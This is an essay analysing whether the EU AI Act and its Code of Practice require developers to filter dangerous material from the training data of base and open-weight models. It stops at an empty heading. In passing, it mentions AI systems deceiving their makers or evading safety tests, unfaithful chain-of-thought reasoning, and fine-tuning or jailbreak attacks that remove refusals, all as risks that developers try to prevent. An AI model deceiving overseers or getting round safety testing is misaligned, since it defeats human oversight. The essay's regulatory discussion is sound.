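# Training-data filtering, base models and open models under the EU AI Act

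## Base models, data filtering and the Act's rules for general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns the general-purpose AI models that such products are built on. These are large models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Companies that supply them in the EU must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. For the most capable models, they must also assess and mitigate large-scale risks.

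No article in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models explicitly requires companies to remove dangerous material from training data, though the chapter's more general duties might still require it. The problem is harder for base models, which have not been trained to refuse requests, and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts.

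To build a model, developers first gather text from web crawls, books, scientific papers and code repositories, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then use software to filter out documents they do not want the model to learn from. In pre-training, which comes next, the model takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Over a very large number of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of science, because all of these help with prediction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use "large pre-training run" to mean this foundational run, which builds general capabilities. Fine-tuning and other post-training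 may follow.

The model at this point is called a base model. It continues text, so if someone types a question about the boiling point of ethanol, it may give the answer, or it may produce four more questions in the style of a chemistry worksheet, since questions on the web often appear in lists. Experienced users get round this by writing text whose natural continuation is what they want, such as three solved problems followed by a fourth without its solution.

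Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. Developers train it on example conversations (instruction tuning), then on ratings of its answers by people or other models, and they train it to refuse some requests. This stage can add skills, particularly in mathematics and programming, but most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pre-training. Training a model to refuse generally leaves that knowledge in the weights, so a chat model that declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may well still contain the explanation.

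Base models are less distinct from instruction-tuned models than they used to be. Many developers now mix instruction-style text into the later part of pre-training, so some base models readily answer questions, and some produce refusals learned from chatbot transcripts on the web. But the developer of a base model has not deliberately trained it to follow instructions or to refuse.

Whether a model is open is separate from whether it is a base model. A company can publish a chat model, a base model or both, or keep a base model in-house permanently. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can monitor requests, block outputs, suspend users and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware, and the developer loses those controls over the copies. An "open-weight" model is not necessarily "open-source", because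 its licence may allow downloads but forbid certain uses. This distinction matters because an exemption in the Act depends partly on the licence.

Filtering is appealing because someone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. If the model never learned the dangerous material, that person has to find the material and teach it to the model. How much harder this is in practice has to be tested.

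### What developers filter out, and why

Developers filter training data for quality more than for anything else. They remove duplicates, spam, website menus and machine-generated gibberish because a model learns more per unit of computation from clean text, and they would do this without a regulator's encouragement.

A second reason to filter is copyright. EU law lets rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining, and a developer that respects an opt-out excludes those works from its training data. A third reason is to remove illegal content. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material, since in many countries a company commits an offence merely by possessing it.

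Developers filter out dangerous knowledge so that the finished model will be unable to help with, for example, a biological weapon. The documents they remove are mostly lawful to own and often very good, such as a careful paper on what makes a virus spread more easily between mammals. A quality filter is no substitute and may work against this aim, because a filter that favours well-written technical prose will tend to keep the virology paper.

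Developers also filter training data to prevent undesired behaviour, where they worry more about what the model will tend to do than about what it will know. The older target is toxic speech, and a newer one is text about AI itself, such as stories in which machines deceive their makers or detailed discussions of how an AI might evade a safety test. Developers worry that a model that has learned to predict such text may behave as the text describes.

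Disputes over filtering and the AI Act are mostly about dangerous knowledge and undesired behaviour. The Act has a separate provision for copyright, criminal law already covers the worst illegal content, and developers have their own reasons to filter for quality.

Removing dangerous knowledge is also technically difficult because few documents contain it. A typical pipeline runs a test that takes little compute, such as a search for suspicious terms, over every document and passes the hits to a classifier, a smaller model that scores each one. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the pipeline as a whole catches 95% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million documents, it removes 95 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 105 harmless documents for each dangerous one. Out of a billion documents, it misses 5,000 dangerous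 ones. Moving the classifier's cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The developer also has to choose the cut-off before pre-training starts, since the direct way to undo a bad choice is to train the model again.

### Two tiers of model

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That is hard to check, so the European Commission uses a proxy in its guidelines. It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, or basic arithmetic steps) and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

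A model's actual capabilities override the proxy in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well, while a smaller model can be one if its capabilities are unusually broad.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties under Articles 53 and 54. It must draw up technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative inside it. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether paid or free. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that some open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties, but never from the copyright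 policy or the summary.

The upper tier consists of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, arising from the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and under Article 51(2) it is presumed to do so once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. Providers in this tier must meet the obligations above and also test their models adversarially, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure against theft (Article 55).

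A common rule of thumb gives a feel for these numbers. Training compute is about six operations per parameter per token:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, and one with a hundred billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP on the same amount of text. The 10^25 threshold may change, since the European Commission was reviewing it in 2026, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

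A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will cross the threshold for the upper tier, and the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins. So a company normally knows that the heavier duties will apply while it can still change what goes into the training data.

A provider may argue that its model does not belong in the upper tier despite its training compute. The European Commission advises providers making this argument to include any evidence that bears on capability, such as how they curated their data. But the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe. It considers that such a model still poses systemic risks and that the safeguards count towards the duty to mitigate them. Filtering therefore looks like a poor way to leave the upper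 tier. A developer that removed every paper on dangerous pathogens from its training data would probably still have a leading model in programming and mathematics, and the Commission would presumably treat the filtering as a mitigation.

### The timetable and the amendment of July 2026

The duties and the power to enforce them started a year apart.

| Date | Event for general-purpose models |
| --- | --- |
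| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

From August 2025 to August 2026, providers had to comply with the rules, but the Commission could not yet fine them. It also promised to treat companies that had signed its voluntary code as acting in good faith if they fell short at first. Enforcement then started on schedule, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Because of the last date in the table, a company that released a model in July 2025 has two years to bring it into line, while a company that released a similar model a month later had no grace period.

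Shortly before enforcement began, the EU made its first substantive amendments to the Act. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Press coverage of a "delay" referred to those rules. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against reading the change as a general pause. That is clearly right for general-purpose models, because Articles 51 to 55, which contain the tiers and the duties, have not changed since 2024. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no changes to them. The only paragraph of Chapter V that changed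 is Article 56(6), on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity across the Union by a formal act.

The amendment addresses training data in one place, outside Chapter V. From 2 December 2026 the Act prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A supplier breaks the rule if it intends that use, or if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such output is foreseeable, reproducible and obtainable without significant technical modification. Recital 12 of the amending regulation lists possible safeguards, with "data cleaning" first, ahead of refusal training and output controls. So the legislators had data filtering in mind in 2026, but they mentioned it in a recital, as one option among several, and for systems that produce these two kinds of material.

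### Which texts bind

The Act's articles are legally binding, while its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, help to interpret them but create no duties of their own. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively settle a dispute about what an article means.

The European Commission's guidelines rank below the Act itself. The Commission says they do not bind providers, but it will base enforcement on the reading they set out, so a company that ignores them is relying on a court to reject that reading. For example, the Court must apply the 10^25 compute threshold because it is in Article 51(2), but it could disregard the 10^23 threshold, which appears only in the guidelines.

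The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the member states accepted it as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same duties as the others but must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it meets them. Recital 41 of the amending regulation (European Parliament and Council of the EU) confirms that codes of this kind give no presumption of conformity, which under the Act comes only from compliance with a European harmonised standard. A recommendation in the Code to filter training data would therefore be evidence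 of what a careful provider does, but not a legal requirement.

Two questions remain. The first is whether the Act requires any provider to filter dangerous knowledge, or text that encourages bad behaviour, out of its training data. The second is whether any model is exempt because it is a base model or because its weights are open. Answering one does not settle the other. A base model could be fully subject to the Act without anyone having a duty to filter its data, and a duty to filter could apply to the largest models, including open ones, but not to a small model in the lower tier.

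## What the Act asks of every provider about training data

Article 53(1) of the Act places four duties on providers in both tiers, and all four concern training data. Three require documentation, and only the copyright duty in point (c) affects what may go into the data. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text as it has stood since July 2026.

| Point | What the provider must do | Who sees the result | Must it leave data out? |
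| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Keep technical documentation of the model | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| (b) | Give information about the model | Companies that build on the model | No |
| (c) | Have a policy for complying with copyright law | No one in particular | Yes, where rights holders have opted out |
| (d) | Publish a summary of the training content | The public | No |

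### Documenting the data

Annex XI sets the minimum contents of the documentation under point (a), and it comes closer to a filtering duty than any other rule for general-purpose models. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, the provider must describe the type and provenance of its data, the number of data points, how it obtained and selected them, and its "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)".

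The duty to describe filtering doesn't oblige a provider to filter. The provider owes only information, filtering appears in that sentence as an example of curation, and the words "where applicable" qualify the whole item. A company that removed duplicates and spam from a web crawl but kept every paper on dangerous pathogens can write exactly that, and its documentation will be complete. If it wrote that it had screened for pathogens when it hadn't, it would breach point (a) only by making the false statement.

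The next few words of the annex support a somewhat better argument. The provider must also describe "all other measures to detect the unsuitability of data sources", which seems to imply that it takes some, and instructions for culturing a pathogen might well count as unsuitable. But "where applicable" qualifies this part too, the Act doesn't define unsuitability, and the same phrase also covers methods for detecting bias. A court would probably hesitate to read a list of things to document as imposing a duty about the data itself, backed by fines.

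The Commission can amend the annexes by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to keep up with technology. It could ask for more detail this way, such as which categories of hazardous material a developer screened for and how many documents its classifier missed. It could not require developers to screen for such material, because the annexes only list the information they must provide.

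Point (b) requires similar information for companies that build products on the provider's model. *Annex XII* again lists the provenance of the data and the curation methodologies, but without the examples. These companies need to know what the model can and can't do, so they may want to know whether filtering removed knowledge their product needs. The maker of a tool for hospital laboratories, for instance, would want to know that the developer had removed most of virology. Providers may withhold trade secrets under point (b), so the description may lack detail.

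Signatories of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) can meet both points by filling in a standard form in its transparency chapter. The open-source exemption covers both points, so providers that qualify for it don't even have to provide the description.

The documentation still matters for filtering because the AI Office can request it and learn whether a developer screened its data. For a model with systemic risk, that information could be relevant to the separate duty in Article 55 to mitigate that risk.

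### The copyright policy

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections). Under point (c), a provider's policy must in particular use state-of-the-art technology to "identify and comply with" these opt-outs, which the Act calls reservations of rights. The provider has to exclude opted-out works or get permission to use them.

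This limits what a model can learn from, and the Code of Practice sets out the details. Five of the Code's 40 measures concern copyright, according to EPRS's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* describes the two that deal with web crawling. Under these, signatories commit not to bypass effective technical protections, and to exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. They also commit to using crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone.

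Earlier drafts asked only for "reasonable efforts" to exclude the infringing sites, whereas the final text requires signatories to exclude them, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This is a filtering rule in the ordinary sense, because it keeps a whole class of sources out of the training data. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* explains that the Code's other copyright commitments include a contact point for rights holders and safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected works.

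The scope of the duty is unsettled. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft* (2025) reports that a German court read the rule on opt-outs to cover any machine-readable declaration, even one in natural language. On that reading, a sentence in a website's terms of use could count, and a provider would need software that can find and interpret such sentences, which is much harder than reading robots.txt. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states in a recital to its copyright chapter that adherence to the Code does not amount to compliance with copyright law, so a signatory could satisfy the AI Office and still lose to a publisher in court.

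These requirements don't depend on how dangerous a text is. Point (c) gives a provider no reason to leave out a paper on viral transmission if its licence allows any reuse, but the provider must respect a cookery writer's opt-out. An opt-out can remove dangerous material by accident, as when a scientific publisher opts out its entire catalogue, including some hazardous virology. But the provider can then buy a licence and put the virology back, or get the same facts from another source, because copyright protects the way an author expresses facts, not the facts themselves.

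Point (c) also weakens the case for reading an implied filtering duty into the rest of Article 53. When legislators wanted providers to keep out material whose rightsholders had reserved their rights, they explicitly required providers to comply with those reservations. The same list contains no comparable requirement for material about weapons or pathogens.

### The public summary and illegal content

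The summary under point (d) has to follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published in July 2025. It covers every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning, and has three parts: general information about the provider, the model and the data; a list of sources; and some aspects of how the provider processed the data.

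The template requires a fairly detailed list of sources. A provider must name each large public dataset it used, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of all the public data it used of that kind, such as text or images. If it crawled the web, it must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. For small and medium-sized companies, the figure is 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The template requires much less detail about curation. The Commission wrote that it had tried to keep the precise way providers curate their data confidential.

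Section 3.2 of the template, "Removal of illegal content", is the part closest to safety filtering. The provider must describe in general terms the measures it took to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law, such as blacklists, keyword searches and classifiers. The Commission calls such measures "advisable" where the data probably contains illegal material, and mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works. It adds that data selection for other purposes, such as making the model more capable, doesn't belong in this section.

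The word "advisable" makes Section 3.2 a recommendation, and it covers only illegal content, whereas most of the documents that worry biosecurity researchers are lawful. Illegal content and the material that worries these researchers overlap most in terrorist content. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online covers instructions for making weapons or hazardous substances for the purpose of a terrorist offence, but it excludes material published for education or research. A bomb-making manual from an extremist forum would probably fall within Section 3.2, but a journal article on the same chemistry would not. A developer that had also removed the journal article could say so in one of the template's optional fields, but would not have to.

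The Commission could not use the template to create a substantive duty that the Act itself doesn't contain. Article 53(1)(d) empowers the AI Office to design a form on which providers summarise their training content, not to decide what that content may be. Providers must use the template under the same article, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ. A provider that leaves Section 3.2 blank risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but the fine would be for a defective summary.

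The Commission seems to agree. In the explanatory notice, it declined to require a list of the individual works in the training data because this would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires. If the article does not extend to this additional disclosure, it certainly does not extend to an order to delete documents. The treatment of older models supports the same reading. A provider whose model was on the market before August 2025 may leave gaps in its summary if the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided that it explains why. This allowance is sensible in a disclosure rule, but in a rule about what the data may contain, it would excuse a provider that had not checked its data.

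The template can embarrass companies. A company that took no steps against child sexual abuse material has to say so in public or publish a false statement. That may change behaviour more than a vaguely worded duty would, at least after companies start publishing the summaries.

Providers were slow to start publishing summaries. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller projects and companies, and a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the template but was not presented as a summary. They scored all five documents against 242 checks, with separate results for transparency and usefulness.

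Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, got the best overall scores, including 100% on both measures for the section on data processing. Microsoft's document got 52% and 0% for that section. The scores depend on how clear and complete the description is, which is appropriate for a disclosure duty, but they are weak evidence of how well a developer filtered its data. A developer that filtered nothing and plainly said so could presumably score well too.

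The summary for a later version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), is an example of what a conscientious provider reports. Its developers say they excluded sources based on robots.txt, removed personal data, deleted duplicates and filtered for quality. This would be useful to a rights holder or a privacy regulator, but less useful to someone trying to work out whether the model had learned dangerous biology, since those filters serve other purposes.

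### Why Article 10 does not fill the gap

Article 10 of the Act sets direct rules for the quality of training data, but they apply to high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. The datasets used to develop such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The provider must examine them for biases that could harm people's safety or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to prevent and mitigate those biases. Article 17 requires the provider's quality management to cover procedures for handling data, including "data filtration".

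Article 10 requires the datasets themselves to meet a standard, so a provider that uses a badly skewed dataset breaks the rule even if it documents the skew honestly. Article 53 sets no such standard for general-purpose models.

Extending Article 10 to general-purpose models would not be simple, because its tests depend on the system's intended purpose. One can ask whether past job applications represent the people a hiring tool will assess, but it is much less clear what a representative and complete dataset would be for a model that writes poetry, debugs code and answers medical questions. The extension would also do little for safety, because Article 10 is aimed at errors and bias. If anything, requiring completeness would be a reason to keep virology papers in the training data.

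A general-purpose model can still become part of a high-risk system, for example when a company builds a hiring tool on top of it. The company selling the tool then has to meet Article 10 once the postponed high-risk rules apply. It is unclear how far that responsibility extends to the trillions of tokens of pre-training data that someone else collected. The information that the model's developer supplies under point (b) is partly meant to help with this, but supplying it doesn't make the developer responsible for meeting Article 10.

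### What Parliament proposed in 2023

The Act might have contained a data-governance duty for general-purpose models. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its amendments to the draft law by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments included a new Article 28b on "foundation models", Parliament's term for roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. The full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database.

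Under Article 28b(2)(b), a provider could "process and incorporate only datasets that are subject to appropriate data governance measures". These were to include checks on the suitability of the sources and on possible biases, with appropriate mitigation. The article applied to every foundation model, including those under open-source licences.

| Subject | Parliament's text of June 2023 | The final Act |
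| --- | --- | --- |
| Data governance | Use only datasets under appropriate governance (all foundation models) | Describe data and curation in the documentation |
| Risk | Reduce and mitigate foreseeable risks (all foundation models) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks (upper tier only) |
| Illegal output | Train the model with adequate safeguards (generative models) | No equivalent in Chapter V |
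| Public summary | Training data under copyright (generative models) | All training content (all general-purpose models) |

As the first row shows, Parliament would have required providers to take measures to examine "the suitability of the data sources and possible biases". Annex XI instead requires them to describe measures to detect "the unsuitability of data sources" and methods to detect "identifiable biases". The subject matter is almost the same, but a condition on using the data has become a documentation requirement.

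This is decent evidence that the legislators chose not to impose a general data-governance duty on these models. A large majority in Parliament had backed wording that would have imposed one, and the final text still addresses the subject without imposing that duty. However, the clause may have been dropped because Parliament traded it for something else in negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states. The EU's Court of Justice considers drafting history but gives more weight to a law's wording, context and purpose.

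It is also doubtful that Article 28b(2)(b) would have required anyone to filter out dangerous knowledge. "Suitability" could perhaps have been read that broadly, but Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* criticised the obligations as vague and treated this one as a rule about biased data. If the clause never clearly covered hazardous biology, its removal is weak evidence of how legislators wanted such material handled.

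Defenders of a filtering duty also argue that a broader duty replaced the clause. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers in the upper tier to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources, and they argue that a rule this general need not mention data. This is partly right, but Parliament's text already had a general duty to mitigate risk, in Article 28b(2)(a), alongside the one on data governance. The negotiators narrowed the general duty to the most capable models and dropped the data governance duty.

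Parliament's separate provision on data does not show that it thought a risk duty alone would leave data uncovered, so it is not a good argument against the filtering duty. Legislators often state a general duty and then spell out part of it as a precaution, and Article 28b has other overlaps of this kind. For example, point (c) required appropriate levels of safety, which a provider could hardly have achieved without mitigating risks under point (a).

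The drafting history is therefore strong evidence that the provider of a lower-tier model has no duty to filter out dangerous material, because no risk duty in Chapter V replaced the dropped clause. For upper-tier models, the history is close to neutral. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that stem from a model's development, which includes the choice of training data. The dropped clause was mostly about bias, so its removal is a weak reason to exclude that choice from Article 55(1)(b).

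## Whether the duty to mitigate systemic risk can require filtering

In Chapter V, only Article 55 imposes a duty to mitigate risk, and it applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Any obligation to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data would therefore have to come from that article. Whether it requires filtering depends largely on how the developer releases the model, because a safeguard that works well on the developer's own servers may be nearly useless once anyone can download the weights.

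### Which models the duty covers

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, the training compute is:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the threshold in Article 51(2) is still 10^25 in the version current since July 2026. The Act therefore presumes this model is in the upper tier.

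In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the estimate, so the true figure here could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 4.7 × 10^25 without changing the result. The total includes the compute a developer uses for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating its own private synthetic data, including the samples it throws away. Safety testing and experiments that only teach the engineers something don't count.

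Filtering hardly changes this calculation. The developer would have to discard about 72% of its tokens to get below the threshold, but a filter for dangerous biology might remove only about 1%, including false positives.

The design of the network matters far more. The rule of thumb applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of them. Training a trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion parameters per token on the same 15 trillion tokens would take roughly 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold. Under Article 51(1), its provider would have a duty to mitigate systemic risk only if the model matched the most advanced ones or the Commission designated it. Either would require someone to assess the model first, whereas a developer can calculate its compute in advance.

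### Whether filtering can take a model out of the upper tier

Article 52(2) (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*) allows a provider whose model crosses the threshold to argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines treat two versions of this argument differently, and filtering does not fit neatly into either.

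Paragraphs 34 and 35 let the provider argue that its model is not among the most advanced, using benchmark results (or forecasts, if it has not yet trained the model) and other evidence such as its data curation. Paragraph 40 rules out the argument that existing or planned mitigations make a highly capable model safe.

Refusal training clearly falls under paragraph 40, since the model still has the knowledge. Filtering is harder to classify. It looks like a mitigation because the developer has taken a safety measure, but it also looks like a lack of capability because the resulting model can't do something. It seems the two paragraphs could give opposite answers about the same dataset.

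The conflict is smaller than it looks, because paragraph 34 compares the model as a whole with the most advanced models. Data curation helps the provider when it explains why the model is weak in general, as when the developer trained it with many passes over a small collection of legal texts in one language. Filtering out only virology doesn't have that effect, because the model is still strong at nearly everything else.

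The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in 2025 lists four systemic risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A biology filter reduces only part of the first risk, and the filtered model would be as good as before at finding software vulnerabilities.

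A real conflict would arise only if a developer filtered out enough data to deal with all four. The developer could then cite Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, under which systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and argue that missing knowledge, unlike monitoring software on a server, is a "specific characteristic" of the model. That is a reasonable reading of Article 52(2), and paragraph 40 does not bind the Court. But a model that couldn't program, persuade or plan would hardly be among the most advanced, so its provider could win under paragraph 34 without challenging paragraph 40.

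The procedure doesn't favour the provider either. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It normally has to notify the Commission before pre-training, so it would be predicting what its filter will achieve. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. Even if the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially. They presumably would if a later training run put the filtered-out material back.

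Filtering therefore earns a leading model no exemption, though it can count towards the mitigation that Article 55(1) requires.

### What Article 55 requires

Point (a) of Article 55(1) requires providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Point (b) requires them to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". According to *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), this duty covers risks that may stem from the development, placing on the market or use of the models.

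Point (a) gives little support to a filtering duty. Testers need a trained model, so they can find dangerous knowledge only after the developer has trained on the data containing it. Their findings would be a good reason to filter the data for the next model.

In point (b), the word "development" describes where a risk comes from but does not specify when the provider must act. The risk of someone stealing a half-trained model, for example, comes from development, and better computer security would mitigate it.

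The word "sources" is a better basis for the argument because, grammatically, the provider must mitigate the sources of a risk as well as assess them. The Act doesn't define the term, but the Code's glossary defines it as covering any factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or in combination with others. The Code's list of potential sources includes capabilities relating to biological and chemical weapons. Filtering acts on those capabilities directly, while monitoring users doesn't change them.

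This does not yet establish a duty to filter. The phrase "including their sources" may mean only that providers must trace risks to their origins. The Code's list of sources also includes release strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", so a company that keeps its weights private has also addressed a source. Training data is not on the list, though it is not exhaustive.

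The recitals show that legislators had the relevant danger in mind. *Recital 110* lists release strategies and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk, and mentions models that lower the barriers to developing biological weapons. *Recital 114* calls for appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle, which the European Commission interprets as starting with pre-training. A provider therefore can't safely assume that it only has to mitigate risk in post-training. But neither recital mentions training data.

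By contrast, the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment, mention "data cleaning", but only for the ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. That ban also covers only circumvention without significant technical modification, a limit that Recital 110 does not contain. Fine-tuning a model to stop it refusing may well be a significant technical modification, so a provider assessing systemic risk probably has to plan for more determined attackers than a supplier complying with the deepfake ban.

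Article 55 also doesn't specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. A company that cut the risk of misuse by a fifth would have mitigated it in the ordinary sense of the word. The Commission's guidelines clarify this a little by calling for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate", and the Code is much more specific.

### What the Code requires of signatories

The Code's safety and security chapter sets out a process that signatories must complete before they place a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories add safeguards and repeat the process.

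Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to set measurable risk tiers defined by what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model might set one tier at explaining textbook microbiology and the next at guiding someone with no laboratory training through making a known pathogen. The developer chooses the tiers itself but must justify them to the AI Office. It must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and for people circumventing or disabling its safeguards.

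Under Measure 4.2, the signatory may then proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or it can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must act before proceeding. It can add safeguards, and where necessary it must restrict the release, withhold the model or withdraw it. It must then assess the risks again.

Since Measure 4.2 covers development and foreseeable risks, it can matter before training ends. Signatories must finalise their safety framework, which describes how they manage these risks, within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. The framework must outline the safeguards each tier will require. Because notification normally comes before pre-training, a signatory should be considering these safeguards at roughly the last point when it can filter the data cheaply.

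Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the signatory must take into account how it will release and distribute the model. The measure gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (using prompts to get round a refusal) as examples of such pressure. Under the Code's glossary, whatever follows "including" is a minimum requirement, so robustness is mandatory.

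The provider does have a choice of method. Measure 5.1 lists eight safeguards as "examples", joined by "and/or". Filtering training data comes first, but the text gives the order no significance. The illustration of filtering concerns behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge. It refers to data that might give a model undesirable tendencies, such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces, which are written-out reasoning steps that don't reflect how a model reached its answer. But the general phrase "filtering and cleaning training data" easily covers virology papers too.

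The Code's security rules set a firmer requirement for checking training data for signs of tampering. A signatory that skips this check, or any other listed security measure, must achieve the same objective by other means. The Code has no similar rule for dangerous material in the training data, although its drafters could have written one.

Recital (a) of the Code acknowledges that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, which is what providers already accept as the best methods. So a developer couldn't dismiss filtering merely because its competitors don't do it.

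Recital (f) gives developers more freedom by recognising alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. It also encourages targeted methods, such as those that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities. This favours a precise filter, or any other method that does less damage to the model's medical knowledge, over a filter that removes most microbiology data.

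### What a signatory must report

Measure 7.3 requires a signatory to describe all of its safety mitigations to the AI Office, explain how they satisfy Measure 5.1 and state their limitations. A company that didn't filter doesn't have to explain that omission as such. But if it relies on refusal training for an open-weight model, it has to explain why refusal training is robust enough. Under Measure 10.1, it must also keep track of its key decisions and be able to justify its choice of methods on request.

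The report must compare the risks with safeguards in place against the risks when the model is "fully elicited", meaning that testers have done their best to bring out everything it can do. Refusal training reduces the risks with safeguards in place but should make little difference to those of the fully elicited model, because the testers work around it. A successful filter reduces both, and it could also keep the model below a risk tier, since the tiers measure capability.

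That advantage depends on the tests being demanding enough. The Code requires testers to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and includes fine-tuning among the techniques. If a plausible attacker could collect the papers the filter removed and train the model on them, the testers should try that too. A filter that performs very well against clever prompts may do much worse in this test.

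### The argument that some developers must filter

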